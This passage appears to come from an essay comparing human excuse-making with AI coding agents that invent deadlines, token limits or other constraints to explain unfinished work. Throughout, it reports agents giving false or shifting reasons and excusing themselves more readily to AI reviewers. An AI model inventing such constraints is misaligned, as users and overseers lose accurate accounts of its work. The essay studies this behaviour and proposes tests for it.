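The surveys cover deliberate lies, but people also deceive themselves. In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem good enough to convince an impartial observer. She called this motivated reasoning. On her account, a tired programmer can convince herself that a bug is minor, but would struggle to believe in a deadline that nobody had mentioned.

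DeepSeek v4 Pro's use of real timing noise as an excuse looks like motivated reasoning in this sense. A deadline with no basis in the agent's instructions or files fits less well, because the agent has no evidence to reason from.

Confabulation fits better because it requires only a plausible story. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, virtually all denied that it could have mattered.

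The main criticism is that the experiment asked people about something they had never noticed. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts accurately while thinking them, but make errors when someone later asks for causes. This limits what the experiment proves, because people do have some access to their own thinking, and a shopper may honestly have felt that the last pair was better. But that feeling does not explain why the last pair seemed better, and the shoppers gave reasons instead of saying they didn't know.

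The criticism would be a reason to favor an agent's written reasoning over its later explanations, but Ericsson and Simon's argument is about human memory and attention and may not hold for a language model.

### People and agents, point by point

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Other people, and often themselves | Users and AI reviewers |
| What they gain | More time, less blame, a better self-image | Possibly higher reward in training; no known benefit during use |
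| Belief in the claim | Anything from a deliberate lie to a sincere mistake | Usually unknown |
| Response to a challenge | They defend, revise or withdraw it, often with the listener's help | They often admit the omission at once, but may later give a new reason |
| Memory of earlier excuses | Both sides usually remember | A new session or reviewer may have no record |

The audience affects both agents' claims and human excuses. Greenblatt's agents made excuses to AI reviewers more readily than to human users. People sometimes make excuses without any audience. In an experiment by Hobden that used distracting music instead of drugs, participants handicapped themselves just as often when they believed their choices and scores were anonymous. An agent's written reasoning is not private in the same way, even if no user reads it, because models learn to write it in training, where it can affect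 their reward.

People also build excuses together. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes a game warden in Virginia who met a hunter with an untagged deer. The warden told him the first thing he had to "remember" was to tag it. The hunter then explained that he had been worried about the heat spoiling the meat and hadn't thought about the tag until he saw the warden. The warden in effect supplied the excuse of forgetting, and the hunter added the details. The paper also cites a study which found that drivers were more likely to justify speeding when the police officer suggested a justification, such as being in a hurry to get somewhere important.

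A user can also give an agent an excuse by asking a question such as "Did you run out of time?", because the agent only has to agree. The engineer in the bank experiment may have done this. A user who wants to know why an agent stopped should therefore ask questions that don't suggest an answer, such as "What did you leave out?", though nobody seems to have measured how much the wording matters.

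Memory is probably the biggest practical difference. Scott and Lyman note that people accept accidents as excuses because accidents are rare. An employee who blames traffic every morning soon loses credibility, especially if nobody can check. An AI reviewer that starts with an empty context window has no record of earlier excuses, so the twentieth claim of "time constraints" can seem as reasonable as the first. A harness could keep a list of the limits an agent has cited and show it to each new reviewer. The list would serve as something like a colleague's memory, but it might also make the reviewer distrust a true claim.

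A person who lies about a family emergency has to remember the lie the next week, but an agent may forget its excuse. The agent keeps the excuse only while it remains in its context or notes, so compaction could remove it, and the agent might then give a contradictory one. However, the banking agent changed its story within a single conversation, so an agent can contradict itself without forgetting.

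### Do agents repeat what programmers write?

If agents learned their excuses from human text, an obvious source is code comments in which programmers admit that their work is unfinished or makeshift. Researchers call such work self-admitted technical debt.

In 2014, Aniket Potdar and Emad Shihab studied code comments in which programmers admit to technical debt. Across four large open-source projects, such comments appeared in 2.4% to 31% of files. Programmers later removed only 26% to 64% of the debt they had admitted to. The public code used to train models will therefore contain many promises to fix something later, including many that nobody kept.

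This is a good match for agents that label a bug "future work" or a "known limitation", but a weaker one for agents that blame a deadline. Typical phrases in the comments were "hack", "fixme" and "temporary solution", which describe the code but not the programmer's reason for leaving it that way. Deadlines appear more often when someone asks for a cause. In the InsighTD surveys of software professionals, they were among the most frequently cited causes of technical debt. If agents are copying people, they probably learned "given time constraints" more from reports, papers and emails than from code.

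Potdar and Shihab also found that the amount of debt programmers admitted in comments did not correlate with time pressure. The result covers all such comments, not just those that mention time, and it doesn't show that programmers invent deadlines. But if models learn from text in which admissions of unfinished work are only loosely connected to real pressure, their own admissions could be just as loosely connected to their actual limits.

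Claims about tokens are harder to explain as copies of human excuses, since people don't run out of output tokens. People do run out of space, as when Pierre de Fermat wrote that a margin was too small to hold his proof. A model could adapt an excuse like that to its own situation, or learn the token version from text that other models wrote. But if the imitation hypothesis allows for adaptation, it can explain almost any excuse.

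A stricter test would compare agents with people across several kinds of document, since people write differently in each. Researchers could stop an agent at the same point in many copies of a session and ask each copy to describe the state of the work in a code comment, a note to the next programmer or a report to a client. They would then compare how often the agent mentions a deadline in each kind of document with how often people do. If the agent is imitating people, it should mention deadlines more often in the kinds of document where people do. This would test where the wording comes from, but it could not explain why agents stop on their own, because the researchers would choose the stopping point.

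### Where the comparison fails

People make excuses partly to protect their self-image. Nobody has shown that an agent has self-esteem, or that protecting it affects what the agent reports. Training could produce the same sentences because graders accepted them. If an agent describes its pressure as "self-imposed", that doesn't show it has self-esteem, since people use that phrase too.

Researchers could adapt the Berglas and Jones experiment to test whether agents protect something that works like a reputation. They could give agents difficult tasks, praise half of the agents for earlier work regardless of its quality, and count the invented constraints that followed. Praise should make these excuses more common if they protect an image of competence, but should make little difference if a length penalty is responsible. An increase would not prove that the agents had self-esteem, because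 they might only have learned how people behave after praise.

Fatigue is another human excuse that fits agents poorly. A person who has worked for twelve hours makes more mistakes and recovers with sleep. Rest would not help an agent with a crowded context window, though clearing the window might. An agent that says it is "tired" therefore points the user toward the wrong remedy.

Greenblatt writes that he would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest for behaving like his agents, but he adds that traits that go together in people may not go together in AIs. A colleague who regularly invented deadlines would probably be untrustworthy in other ways, while an agent that invents them may still be reliable on work that is easy to check.

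Human deadlines are often real. In the student surveys, 99% to 100% of respondents had made at least one legitimate excuse, and even a person with no deadline has to stop to eat and sleep. So readers are used to believing a colleague who says that time ran out. An agent can make the same claim on a project with no due date, in a harness that would let it work until the following week.
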